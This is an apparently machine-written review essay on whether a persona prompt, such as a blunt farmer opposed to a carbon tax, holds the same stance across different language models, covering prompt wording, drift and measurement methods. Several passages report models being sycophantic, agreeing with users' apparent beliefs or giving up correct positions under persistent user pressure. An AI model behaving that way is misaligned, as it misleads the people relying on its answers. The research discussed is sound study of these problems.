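# Stance stability under persona prompting: does a fixed persona hold the same position on different language models?

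## What a fixed persona is meant to hold constant

A persona prompt tells a language model which person to speak as. Researchers use these prompts to get answers that seem to come from a particular kind of person, such as a retiree in India or a devout rural voter. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* that researchers increasingly treat the answers as evidence about human behaviour, for example when piloting a survey. Researchers also use persona prompts to fill simulated social networks and debates, and to play the user when testing other models. Often they give one persona to several models, treat the persona as fixed, and attribute any remaining differences in the answers to the models.

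A researcher might write a persona of a blunt 58-year-old farmer who opposes a carbon tax, give this text to two models, and ask each whether the government should introduce the tax. On Model A, the farmer rejects it outright because it would raise the price of his diesel and fertiliser. On Model B, he complains about the same costs but adds that he could live with the tax if the money came back to rural areas. Both answers sound like a farmer, and a reader who saw only one would probably find nothing wrong with it. But if the researcher compares how well the two models argue, the comparison will be between arguments for different opinions.

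### Prompts, turns and runs

A persona prompt usually sits in the system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that the model can see throughout. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) used the system prompt to tell six models that they were patients with an eating disorder and should "respond in first person, in character, at all times", and added the clinical details of one of five published cases. A turn is one message from the other speaker together with the model's reply. A run is one complete conversation, with no memory of earlier ones. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt can differ. Haase and colleagues therefore planned 50 runs for every combination of model, case and prompt in their first experiment.

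The underlying model is the language model that plays the persona. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a name and much of their training. A stance is the position a speaker takes on a stated proposition, including its direction (for or against) and its strength. The farmer's assigned stance is the one in his prompt, opposition to the tax. His baseline stance is the one he expresses when the researcher first asks him, before anyone has argued with him, and on Model B it already differs from his assigned stance.

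A model also has a default stance, the position it expresses without a persona. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *PReSS*, gave 19 economic statements to 12 models without a persona and found that a model's overall leaning was a poor predictor of its position on a given topic. Left-leaning models took right-leaning positions on 27.6% of topics. On one statement, an OLMo model took a left-leaning position and a Gemma model took a right-leaning one, and neither changed its position when the researchers added an argument against it.

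These defaults come from training, though researchers disagree about which part of it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training texts of three open models and compared the stances in those texts with the models' own on eight policy issues, including environmental protection. The correlation was 0.88 and was already present in most base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had post-training, where developers train a model on example answers and on preferences between answers. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about countries. They made seven pairs of base and post-trained models choose which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training,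 Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1, and in six of the seven pairs the view of China moved in the direction the developer's home country would suggest.

The two results may both be right, since they concern different opinions and use different questions. Bladon and Bent also allow that a base model could have a leaning that a forced choice doesn't reveal, and a correlation over eight issues cannot establish causation. Either way, two models can start from different defaults on a carbon tax, and the same persona prompt then has to move them by different amounts to reach the same position. It also matters how resistant each default is to change. When Kabir and colleagues prompted or fine-tuned models towards the opposite ideology, the positions that had withstood counterarguments also changed less.

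### Four kinds of stability

When researchers call a persona stable, they may mean that its position stays the same across repeated runs, rewordings of the prompt, turns of a conversation, or underlying models. Drift is a change in the expressed stance from the baseline over the turns of a conversation. The farmer persona can be stable in some of these senses but not others. The invented scores below rate its answers from 1 (firmly against the tax) to 7 (firmly for it).

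| What the researcher records | Farmer on Model A | Farmer on Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answer, in nearly all of 50 runs | 2 | 3 |
| First answer, after rewording the persona prompt | 2 | 5 |
| Answer after ten turns with a supporter of the tax | 3 | 3 |

The farmer's position is stable across runs on both models. Rewording the prompt doesn't change it on Model A but makes him a mild supporter of the tax on Model B. Ten turns of argument soften his position on Model A but don't change it on Model B. His positions on the two models differ at the start, but a researcher who asked only after the tenth turn would find a perfect match, because his position on Model A would have drifted to the one he holds on Model B.

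Real personas show much the same patterns, at least for psychological traits. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) had seven models play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, scored from 0 to 36. Each model filled in a questionnaire as its persona, and three other language models, called judge models, rated what the persona had said. In a study of opinions, judge models would rate the stance expressed in the text. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the moderate persona's self-reported score averaged 15.7, with a standard deviation of 0.8 across runs. On GPT OSS 120B, the average was 22.1. The format of the prompt mattered about as much. Across all models, the moderate persona averaged 21.1 when the prompt described it in sentences and 15.1 when the prompt gave the same traits as ratings. The two measures gave different answers on whether this persona drifted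 in longer conversations. Between turns 6 and 18, its self-reported scores did not change, while the judge models' ratings fell by 2.4 points.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues nevertheless conclude that persona expression carries over between models, because the choice of model accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in self-reports and the persona for 92.3%. That comparison makes a six-point gap between two models look small, because the personas ranged from almost no symptoms (1.2 points on average) to severe ones (29.0). The analysis also represents each language model by a single constant that raises or lowers every persona's score equally. If one model exaggerates the moderate persona's symptoms but not the severe one's, most of that difference is counted as unexplained variance rather than as an effect of the model.

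Researchers use the term persona–model interaction for the extent to which a persona's effect differs between models. Zhou and colleagues looked for it in seven pairs of small open models, each made up of an earlier and a later training stage. They changed one persona attribute at a time, such as risk tolerance, measured how far the answers shifted, and calculated how much training had amplified or shrunk each attribute's effect. They then used the pattern from one pair to predict the pattern in another. In 40 of 42 attempts, adjusting only the pattern's overall size gave a worse prediction than treating all attributes alike. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but brought no significant gain. Zhou and colleagues write that persona effects can be predictable without transferring from one model to another.

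The percentages were very different in the eating-disorder study, where the underlying model accounted for 49% of the variance in symptom scores and the patient's case for 14%. This is presumably partly because all five personas had an eating disorder, so they differed less from one another than the ADHD personas did. By the other tests they were very steady. For five of the six models, the scores varied between runs by only 2–4% of their average, and over nine exchanges they rose by at most 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Yet the same patient with purging disorder scored 4.08 on Claude and 5.37 on Llama. A study that gives one farmer persona to several models has no variance between personas, so the useful measure there is how many points apart the models' versions of the farmer are, rather than a percentage of variance.

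An average can also hide changes in individual answers. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested models with 41 personas on multiple-choice questions with correct answers, under 48 combinations of prompt format and temperature (which controls how random the output is). For Qwen2.5-7B, a persona's accuracy differed by only about one percentage point between two combinations. Yet of the questions a persona got right under at least one combination, it got only about 42% right under all of them. The paper measured accuracy rather than opinion, but the farmer's average over twenty climate questions could likewise stay the same while his answers to individual questions changed.

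Models' stances are more stable under rewording on some topics than on others. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), which used no personas, no model changed its initial stance on the blockade of Qatar when asked in any of four other ways.

### Two uses of a fixed persona

Researchers rely on stability across models for two purposes. One is to compare models playing the same persona. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated a social network and rotated its personas among five models across simulations. With everything else in the assignment held fixed, the same persona drew 11.5 comments per post on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 on Magistral-Small. In networks of four models, the underlying model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post and the persona 5.6%. *Too Nice to Tell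 the Truth* (2026) compares models on a larger scale. It had 13 models each play 275 personas and also answer as a plain assistant, to measure how often a persona agrees with whatever opinion a user states.

Neither study measured whether the personas held the same opinions on every model. This omission matters when comparing how persuasively models argue, because a shift in stance would confound the comparison. A study of how models portray a given person can instead count the shift as part of its result.

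The other purpose is to use the persona as a stimulus. The farmer is then a simulated user, and the researcher studies how various models respond to him. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play a user with a fixed false belief who pressed seven models for up to 25 turns. The prompt forbade the user to concede or soften the belief and required a new argument every turn. For this purpose, the user has to keep the same position whatever the tested model replies, and the results should not depend on which model plays the user.

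Tang and colleagues' results depended on which model played the simulated user. When they replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with the weaker Haiku 4.5 in that role, the share of questions on which DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to hold the correct position fell from 92% to 75%. Haiku may simply have argued less well for the same belief, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the simulated user's stance shifted.

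In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) avoided the problem by having no model play the user. He wrote four messages for each scene in advance, such as those of a maths teacher who insists that 5 × 9 is 54, and sent them word for word to 60 models regardless of the replies, so the user's side could not vary between models. But a scripted user cannot react to what the model says, which probably weakens the pressure. When Tang and colleagues tried fixed scripts on DeepSeek V4 Pro, it failed on 20% of questions within five turns, compared with 50% with the adaptive user.

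Many simulated users have a task, such as changing an airline booking, rather than an opinion to defend. The choice of model playing the user can still affect how well the agent scores. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent's average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that an agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between two versions of Claude Sonnet playing the user. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), however, the agent's two scores varied little across user models, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4.

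*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) comes closer to the farmer's situation. Huang took real conversations in which a user had stated a position and an assistant had either challenged or endorsed it, and had several models write the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each, and Claude Opus 5.5, on a smaller sample, after 43.4% and 23.6%. Luna tended to dispute whatever was factually wrong, including the position it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, the user had argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole and the assistant had agreed, but Luna, writing as the user, objected that the argument fails. The user's position came from the conversation and not from a persona prompt, which might have tied Luna to it more firmly. Still, a model playing a farmer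 who opposes the carbon tax for a mistaken reason could also dispute the farmer's position.

### Equal prompts and equal positions

All of this work assumes, to varying degrees, that two models given the same persona prompt will express the same stance, with the same direction and strength, both at the first question and later in the conversation. No one expects an exact match, but a persona prompt does bring models' answers closer together. Without a persona, the models that Haase and colleagues checked scored from 0.17 to 5.45 on the symptom scale, though the questions about food may have primed some of them. With the purging-disorder persona, all six models scored between 4.08 and 5.37. Whether the remaining gap is acceptable depends on how large a difference between models the researcher hopes to detect, and on whether the test can separate the model's effect from the persona's.

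A persona can be stable across models without resembling real people. The actual patient with purging disorder scored 2.64, so every model exaggerated her symptoms, and closer agreement among the models would not have made the persona more accurate. Haase and colleagues call their personas "too stable and too inaccurate". *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds a similar problem in simulated users. The 31 it tested were more uniform and more cooperative than 451 people doing the same tasks.

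An unrealistic farmer persona can still be useful for comparing models, provided that it is equally unrealistic on all of them. Some real farmers reject a carbon tax outright, and others would accept one if the money were returned to them, so the answers from Model A and Model B could both be realistic even though the persona failed to hold the farmer's position constant.

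## How a persona prompt states demographics, style and position

The description "a blunt 58-year-old farmer who opposes a carbon tax" leaves a lot for each model to fill in, and Model A and Model B may have filled it in differently. A researcher who wanted to leave less open might write this:

> You are Tom Hale, a 58-year-old man. You grow wheat and raise cattle on a family farm. You left school at 18 and are married with two grown children. You speak bluntly and in short sentences. You rarely hedge, and you don't apologise for your views. You oppose the introduction of a carbon tax. You feel strongly about this. You listen to other people, but you change your mind only when someone gives you a good reason that you had not considered. You are talking about politics with a neighbour. Reply as Tom, in the first person, in at most four sentences. Do not mention that you are a language model.

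The first paragraph of the prompt gives Tom's demographics, and nothing in it concerns taxes or the climate. The second describes how he speaks. The prompt then states his assigned stance, the strength of his conviction, his openness to change and the instructions for the conversation.

Even this prompt doesn't fully fix Tom's position. Feeling strongly could put him at 1 or 2 on the seven-point scale. The prompt also doesn't define a "good reason", so a model whose default answers favour carbon taxes might have Tom give way quickly. The conversation instructions can affect the position too, because people are usually more courteous to a neighbour than to a politician, and four sentences leave little room for concessions.

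The biggest difference is between the demographic lines and the stance line. If the researcher keeps only the first paragraph, the model has to infer a married 58-year-old farmer's view of a carbon tax from what it has learned about such people, stereotypes included. Two models may infer different views. The stance line gives both models the direction, but they still have to supply the reasons. Tom might oppose the tax because diesel would cost more, because he doesn't trust the government with the money, or because he doubts that the climate is changing. A promise to return the revenue to rural areas addresses the first reason but probably neither of the others. So Tom could give the same first answer on two models and then react differently to the same argument.

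Published prompts often mix the two kinds of line. An example in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a college-educated white man in his thirties who is a strong Democrat and rarely follows politics. It adds that his views on climate policy are "somewhat more conservative than most people who share your general politics". This line gives his stance only relative to other liberal Democrats, so the model must infer where they stand on climate policy and how far his position is from theirs. Two models that infer different positions for liberal Democrats will also give him different positions.

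*Greener Than Humans?* (2026) uses the same sentence, "You are a/n [identity]", for all 11 of its identities. Some are jobs, such as chief financial officer, and others are types of environmental attitude, such as "Populist-Opposing", which come close to assigning a stance. The study also uses "I am a/n [identity]", which describes the user, to test for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user's apparent beliefs. A persona prompt therefore has to make clear that the model should answer as Tom, since a model that treats him as the user might agree with him out of sycophancy.

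### Wording the demographics

Many researchers describe a persona only by its demographics. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, collected the prompts from 47 papers and found that they differed mainly in how they assigned the role and how they signalled who the person was. To assign the role, 30 papers addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), 14 used the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and four used an interview format, in which the prompt contains a few questions with the persona's answers and the model answers the next one. To signal who the person was, most papers used an ordinary description, 12 used labelled categories ("a person of gender 'female'"), and four gave only a name, such as "Ms. Hernandez".

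Lutz and colleagues tested all nine combinations of the three formats and three kinds of cue on five open models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The personas came from 15 groups, which crossed five racial or ethnic categories with three genders. Each model described itself as the persona, wrote a social media username and bio, and answered 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The survey task covered only eight groups, because the human data had no nonbinary or Middle Eastern category.

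The prompt's wording clearly affected the self-descriptions. Lutz and colleagues counted the words, such as "heritage" and "resilience", that each group's personas used significantly more often than white or male personas did. On all five models, names and the interview format produced the fewest such words. A smaller change, from "You are" to "Act as", had no significant effect on how unevenly the groups used these words.

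Survey answers changed much less between prompts. Lutz and colleagues compared them with real people's answers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution of answers into another. On OLMo-2-7B, the model closest to the human answers, the average distance was 0.12 for two of the interview prompts and 0.14 for the other seven prompts. Random answers scored 0.25. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worse than random, at least partly because they put nearly all their probability on one option. Llama gave a single answer a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases, although its top answer was often the one most of the group preferred.

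Similar distances don't show that the persona's opinion stayed the same, since two prompts can miss the human answers in opposite directions.

Models can respond very differently to the same demographic words. Given an ordinary third-person description, OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in a language other than English. The smaller OLMo-2-7B, from the same developer, did so in 3.8% of cases. In the interview format, both wrote only in English. The prompt didn't mention language, so each model made its own inference from the word "Hispanic". The word "farmer" could likewise lead one model to adopt a folksy accent or express a dislike of regulation, but have little effect on another.

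Lutz and colleagues put every persona in the user's message because most earlier papers had done so. Gemma often dropped the persona and answered as an AI assistant, particularly in the interview format. Lutz and colleagues suspect that the persona conflicted with an instruction in the system prompt to behave as an assistant. They expect fewer lapses if the persona is in the system prompt, but they did not test this.

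Some demographic lines reveal more about a person's opinions than others. According to *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Giorgi and colleagues found in 2024 that political ideology had the largest influence on what personas wrote and gender the smallest. Tom's prompt doesn't mention ideology. Adding "conservative" would help a model guess his view of a carbon tax but wouldn't specify it.

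### Adding more detail

*More Is Not More* (Yao, July 2026) tested five depths of persona description on seven models. The first described only a helpful assistant. The second gave an occupation in one sentence, the third added name, age, race, gender and location, and the fourth added education, income, marital status, religion and political leaning. The fifth added a life story of about 150 words. The same 20 personas appeared at every depth except the first, and they answered 100 open-ended questions taken from real users' conversations.

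To measure how varied the opinions were, Yao used a language model to extract each separate opinion from the answers and a second model to turn each opinion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Yao then averaged the distance between all pairs of opinions on the same question. Higher scores in this table mean more varied opinions.

| Model | No persona | Occupation | Basic demographics | More demographics | Life story |
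| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 0.598 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.676 | 0.702 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.577 | 0.610 | 0.580 | 0.589 | 0.597 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.629 | 0.713 | 0.694 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.623 | 0.708 | 0.683 | 0.686 | 0.705 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.535 | 0.576 | 0.595 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.626 | 0.654 | 0.651 | 0.658 | 0.665 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.607 | 0.683 | 0.676 | 0.681 | 0.695 |

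The occupation alone accounted for most of the gain on most models. Adding basic demographics raised the score on DeepSeek and Llama but lowered it on Gemini, Kimi and GPT-5.4-mini. On GPT-5.4-mini, it cancelled nearly all of the gain from the occupation. Human judges who compared 42 pairs of answers chose the answer with basic demographics as the broader one less often than the answer with an occupation alone (29% against 38% of judgments), but this difference was not statistically significant.

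Yao suggests that extra attributes may push a model towards a stereotype or towards keeping the character consistent. Another possible explanation is the instruction "Respond from that perspective", which ends the occupation version of the example prompts but is missing from the version with basic demographics. The experiment also adds several attributes at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

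The score measures variety, not position. Two farmers who oppose a carbon tax, one because of diesel and the other because of distrust, can add to the variety while holding the same stance. A political leaning could also move a persona a long way on one issue without making the whole set of opinions more varied. But the results show that the same extra lines can have opposite effects on different models, which is a persona–model interaction. This is a reason to doubt that more biography will bring Tom's position on two models closer together.

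### Which lines the model relies on

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) looked at how strongly each line of a persona prompt affects the answers. They built 14,000 personas from European Social Survey respondents in 28 countries. Each prompt gave the respondent's country, nine facts about their circumstances (such as age and income), and their ratings of 21 personal values (such as following rules or caring for nature). Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions from the survey that the respondent had also answered. The prompts did not include the respondent's answers to those questions.

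Suchecki and Florès used a regression to predict the answers from the 31 attributes and tested it on people whose data it had not used. The attributes predicted 19% of the variance in the real respondents' answers, compared with 70% for Gemini and 73% for GPT-5-mini. Part of this gap arises because the models' answers varied less overall, so Suchecki and Florès also expressed the predicted variation as a share of the total variation in human answers. On that scale, the attributes still accounted for 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. They call this over-determination, because the model stays close to its typical answer for a profile, while real people with that profile disagree with one another. Asking GPT-5-mini again restored little of this disagreement, since the variation between its runs was only 12% of the variation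 that the attributes left unexplained in people.

A harmless-looking biographical line in a prompt can unintentionally change a persona's stance. When a value in the prompt was close in meaning to the question, both models relied on it heavily. On a question about how far people feel a personal responsibility to reduce climate change, the line about caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 54% in Gemini's. In people, that value accounted for 25%, less than their country did. If a researcher who wants a fixed persona writes that Tom loves his land and wants to protect it for his grandchildren, a model may make him more supportive of a carbon tax.

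The two models also used the rest of the prompt differently. Personal circumstances made up 33% of the predictable variation for Gemini and 21% for GPT-5-mini. The average answer across the same 14,000 personas could also differ from the real respondents' average in opposite directions. Gemini's personas were less trusting of other people than the real respondents by 0.56 standard deviations, and GPT-5-mini's were more trusting by 0.49. On whether immigrants make a country a better place to live, Gemini's were more negative by 0.27 and GPT-5-mini's more positive by 0.73. On both questions, the models were about one human standard deviation apart. However, their errors were in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions, and both models made the personas more worried about climate change than the real respondents were.

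In a further test with 1,000 personas, Suchecki and Florès removed the three attributes that most influenced the answer to each question. About half of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers that came from the persona disappeared. The answers were still not random, because the model relied on a few of the remaining attributes.

The design may exaggerate the importance of values, because Suchecki and Florès always put them last, directly before the question. If the persona details closest in meaning to the question influence models most, a line stating Tom's view of a carbon tax should outweigh his age, his farm and his love of the land. A stance line would then be better than demographics for giving two models the same starting position, but the study did not test this because its personas had no stance lines.

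### Turning a belief into a sentence

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (August 2026) studies how models persuade one another over ten rounds. Each persona consists only of an identifier, a role and a stance on one of 55 policy statements, such as "A carbon tax should be imposed on all fossil fuel emissions." Unlike a demographic persona, it has no age, job or manner of speaking.

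Each persona starts with a number between 0 (complete disagreement) and 1 (complete agreement), calculated from its place in a social network. A fixed scale of sentences converts the number into words, with one version for networks with one persuader and another for networks with two persuaders on opposite sides.

| Start of the sentence in the prompt | Belief, two persuaders | Belief, one persuader |
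| --- | --- | --- |
| You strongly disagree | below 0.14 | – |
| You somewhat disagree | 0.14–0.29 | – |
| You are starting to lean toward disagreeing | 0.29–0.43 | – |
| You have no strong opinion yet | 0.43–0.57 | below 0.3 |
| You are starting to lean toward agreeing | 0.57–0.71 | 0.3–0.5 |
| You somewhat agree | 0.71–0.86 | 0.5–0.7 |
| You strongly agree | 0.86 or above | 0.7 or above |

In a network with two persuaders, Tom would strongly disagree with the statement if his belief were 0.1. The ladder gives the direction and strength of his position in a single sentence. It also means the researcher doesn't have to write each persona by hand, which would introduce accidental differences.

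The same belief number can produce different instructions in the two settings. A belief of 0.2 becomes "no strong opinion" in the network with one persuader, where nobody is on the opposing side and the scale stops at neutral, but "somewhat disagree" in the other setting. The sentences also differ in more than strength. "Starting to lean" suggests that the persona's opinion is already moving, and the neutral sentence adds that the persona is open to other perspectives. If neutral personas later change their minds more often, the wording of their prompt may be part of the reason.

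Even with the ladder, "somewhat disagree" may also produce different strengths of disagreement in different models. But the experiment measures each listener's belief before the first round, so a researcher using a similar ladder can compare the position the model expresses with the one the prompt assigned.

Conviction and openness appear elsewhere in the study's prompts. The persuaders are told, in capitals, that they "STRONGLY BELIEVE" the statement and have to convince others. The experiment fixes their belief at the end of the scale and never measures it, so it can't show whether this line kept them there. Each time the experiment asks the listeners for their belief, the prompt gives them permission to "update your beliefs based on compelling arguments and new information". This probably makes them easier to persuade than Tom would be with his demand for a good reason, and much easier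 than the simulated user of Tang and colleagues, whose prompt forbade any concession. A comparison between models should use the same openness line throughout and report it, since results for personas with and without permission to change their minds aren't comparable.

None of these prompts gives Tom a reason for his position. The researcher could add that the tax would raise Tom's fuel and fertiliser bills and that he can't pass the cost on to buyers. Tom would then be more likely to defend the same objection on every model. However, his character would be narrower, and an opponent who can answer that one objection may win more easily.

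### Manner of speaking and apparent conviction

The line about Tom's bluntness isn't about carbon taxes, but it can make his opposition sound firmer or weaker. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, October 2026) studies how well models follow style instructions when they play customers in conversations with five customer-service agents. It describes each of eight personas in two ways. One version uses adjectives and descriptions, so an anxious customer is "hesitant" and "apologetic". The other sets levels, from none to high, for eight countable features of speech, including hedging, politeness, filler words and message length.

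To check the result, Konnelly and colleagues counted the features in 4,103 conversations. For each feature, such as hedging, they calculated whether the personas that should use it more did so. A score of 1 means the personas came out in exactly the order the prompts specified, and 0 means no relationship. When the prompts used levels instead of adjectives, the score rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on GPT-5-mini and from 0.24 to 0.63 on Claude Opus 5. On Gemini 3.1 Pro it stayed at 0.02. Scores for two settings of Gemini 3.5 Flash and for the open model Gemma 4 also stayed close to zero, so the model family mattered more than the model's capability.

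Besides the levels, the second version of each persona added a backstory, a certainty rating and a set of rules against sounding like an assistant. In a follow-up test without the rules, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 0.62 to 0.49, still far above the 0.18 it reached with adjectives.

Tom, a blunt farmer, may be a hard persona to maintain, because his bluntness consists mostly of not hedging, softening or thanking people, and a model that reverts to its default style will lose it. The personas that were easiest to tell apart had conspicuous habits, such as the anxious customer's hedges and apologies. The busy customer and the technical expert, whose style consisted mostly of leaving things out, could be told from the others no better than chance. The instructions barely changed how polite the models were, because they were already polite.

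Konnelly and colleagues measured style, not opinion, but their account of language explains why the two are hard to separate. In linguistics, "stance" covers how certain a speaker sounds, how they relate to the listener, and whether they approve of something. A hedge such as "I think maybe" makes a speaker sound less certain even if their view is the same. Tom could answer the question about the tax with "No. It would finish farms like mine," or with "I'm not really sure, but I suppose I'd be against it, because it might be hard on farms like mine." Both answers oppose the tax for the same reason, but most readers would think Tom was more firmly against it if he gave the first.

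A judge model may also treat hedging as a weaker stance. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), which compares different ways of signalling the same persona, has a judge model rate texts on a five-point stance scale. A text that argues only in favour of something scores 1, and adding a qualifying statement raises the score to 2. On such a scale, a model that ignores the instruction not to hedge could make Tom look less opposed to the tax than a model that follows it would. The researcher can check by changing only the style line. If the judge's rating of Tom's speech changes but his answer to a seven-point question stays the same, the line has probably changed how sure he sounds and not his opinion.

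## How a persona's position is measured

Researchers measure a persona's stance by having a judge model rate it or by asking the persona to answer on a seven-point scale. They also make the persona choose between options, have a judge decide only whether it has switched sides, or calculate how far the meaning of its answers has shifted. The same conversation can look stable by some of these measures and unstable by others.

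### Error, drift and reversal

Suppose Tom rates the statement "The government should not introduce a carbon tax" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Let $s^*$ be his assigned stance, $s_0$ his baseline stance and $s_t$ his stance after turn $t$. A researcher can then calculate:

- the error against the assigned stance, $s_t - s^*$
- the drift, $s_t - s_0$
- whether Tom has reversed, which means that $s_0$ and $s_t$ lie on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint $m$, or $(s_0 - m)(s_t - m) < 0$

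The prompt assigns Tom a 5. He answers 5 before the conversation, then 5, 4 and 3 after the first three turns. His drift is 3 − 5 = −2, half the length of the scale, which a study that averages drift would report as a large change. But 3 is the midpoint, so he has moved to neutral without reversing, and a study that counts reversals would report that he held his position.

His error is also −2, because he started at the stance the prompt assigned him. Drift and error differ when the first reading doesn't match the assigned stance. If Tom starts at 4 on another model and stays there, his drift is zero and his error is −1 throughout. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which tested ways to keep ADHD personas from fading over 28 turns, compared each persona with its own first reading. The paper acknowledges that the intervention can then preserve an inaccurate first reading.

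The sign of the drift depends on which side the persona is on. If Tom's neighbour has an assigned stance of 1 and also ends at 3, her drift is +2. The average of her drift and Tom's −2 is zero, although both have given up their positions. A study with personas on both sides should reverse the sign for one side before averaging. A persona that starts at the end of the scale can move in only one direction, so random variation in its later answers will look like softening.

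### Agreement scales

With an agreement scale, the researcher gives the persona a statement and a set of labelled numbers, and the persona picks a number. The answer shows the direction and strength of the persona's position, and nobody has to interpret it. But two models may use the scale differently, with one answering 5 when it plays a firm opponent and the other answering 4. The number can also depend on details of the questionnaire unrelated to the persona.

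Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) measured this second problem with personality questionnaires in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They gave open models the same questions in 250 different orders, one at a time, with earlier questions and answers still visible and the temperature set to 0. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. If Tom's answers varied this much, the difference between two single readings in different question orders would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points even if his opinion stayed the same. Question order could therefore explain a half-point gap between two models, but probably not his two-point drift.

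The variation differed between personas and between models. A Buddhist monk persona answered more consistently than the plain assistant, and a persona with schizophrenia less consistently. Models that reasoned step by step before answering usually varied more than models that answered directly. Rewording the questions caused more variation than reordering them in the four largest models, but not in the smaller ones. These results concern traits, and an opinion that the prompt states outright may well be steadier. Still, averaging over several question orders is safer than using one fixed order for every model, which would hide the problem because each model could react to that order differently.

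### Forced choices

In a forced choice, the persona has to pick an option, such as "introduce the tax" or "don't introduce it", with no neutral option available, and the researcher records the pick. Tom's first three readings would all be recorded as choices against the tax, and his fourth, which is neutral, could be recorded as either option. His move from 5 to 4 would not show up, and his move to 3 might look like a reversal.

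Repeating the question over 50 runs gives the share of runs in which Tom opposes the tax. This share measures how reliably he picks a side, but it is a weaker measure of how strongly he feels, since a mild opponent could pick "don't introduce it" all 50 times.

Guerra-Solano and Li developed three measures of how much multiple-choice results change between experimental settings, which in their study were combinations of persona wording, question format and temperature. The first, $I_A$, is the average gap in accuracy between two settings. For a set of settings $K$ and a set of personas $P$:

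$$I_A = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \frac{1}{\binom{|K|}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\mathrm{Acc}(p,k_i) - \mathrm{Acc}(p,k_j)\right|$$

The second, $I_O$, concerns the study's conclusions. It ranks the personas by accuracy in each setting and takes the standard deviation of each persona's rank, giving more weight to settings in which the personas' accuracies are far apart. It then averages over personas and multiplies by the average spread in accuracy. The third, $I_Q$, looks at individual questions. If $C(p,k)$ is the set of questions that persona $p$ answers correctly in setting $k$, then:

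$$I_Q = 1 - \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \frac{\left|\bigcap_k C(p,k)\right|}{\left|\bigcup_k C(p,k)\right|}$$

Zero means perfect stability on all three. The table shows the results over 48 settings, with $I_Q$ as a percentage.

| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy gap ($I_A$) | Change in ranking ($I_O$) | Correct answers not shared ($I_Q$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.1% | 3.7 points | 18.8 | 99.96% |
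| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3% | 3.0 points | 5.8 | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 points | 14.3 | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8% | 1.0 points | 4.5 | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7% | 1.6 points | 4.8 | 52.8% |

A researcher could apply these measures to opinions by replacing "correct" with "on the side of the assigned stance". $I_A$ would then show whether Tom's overall opposition to climate policies depends on the format, and $I_Q$ whether he opposes the same policies each time. $I_O$ is useless for a single persona because it always ranks first. The researcher could instead rank the models and check whether Tom is more opposed on Model A than on Model B in every format.

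Adding a setting never lowers $I_Q$, because it can only shrink the set of shared questions or enlarge the total. Models are therefore comparable only over the same settings. A model that often guesses will also score close to 100%, which probably explains part of the result for Llama-3.2-1B.

The question format caused more instability than the temperature did, and formats that included a request for an explanation were among the least stable. A low temperature is therefore not enough to show that a persona's choices are reliable.

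### Free text and judge models

A judge model receives the persona's reply, the proposition and scoring instructions, and returns a label or a number. It can score what Tom says to his neighbour, so researchers don't have to ask him for a rating. But if he talks only about the weather, his reply contains no stance to score.

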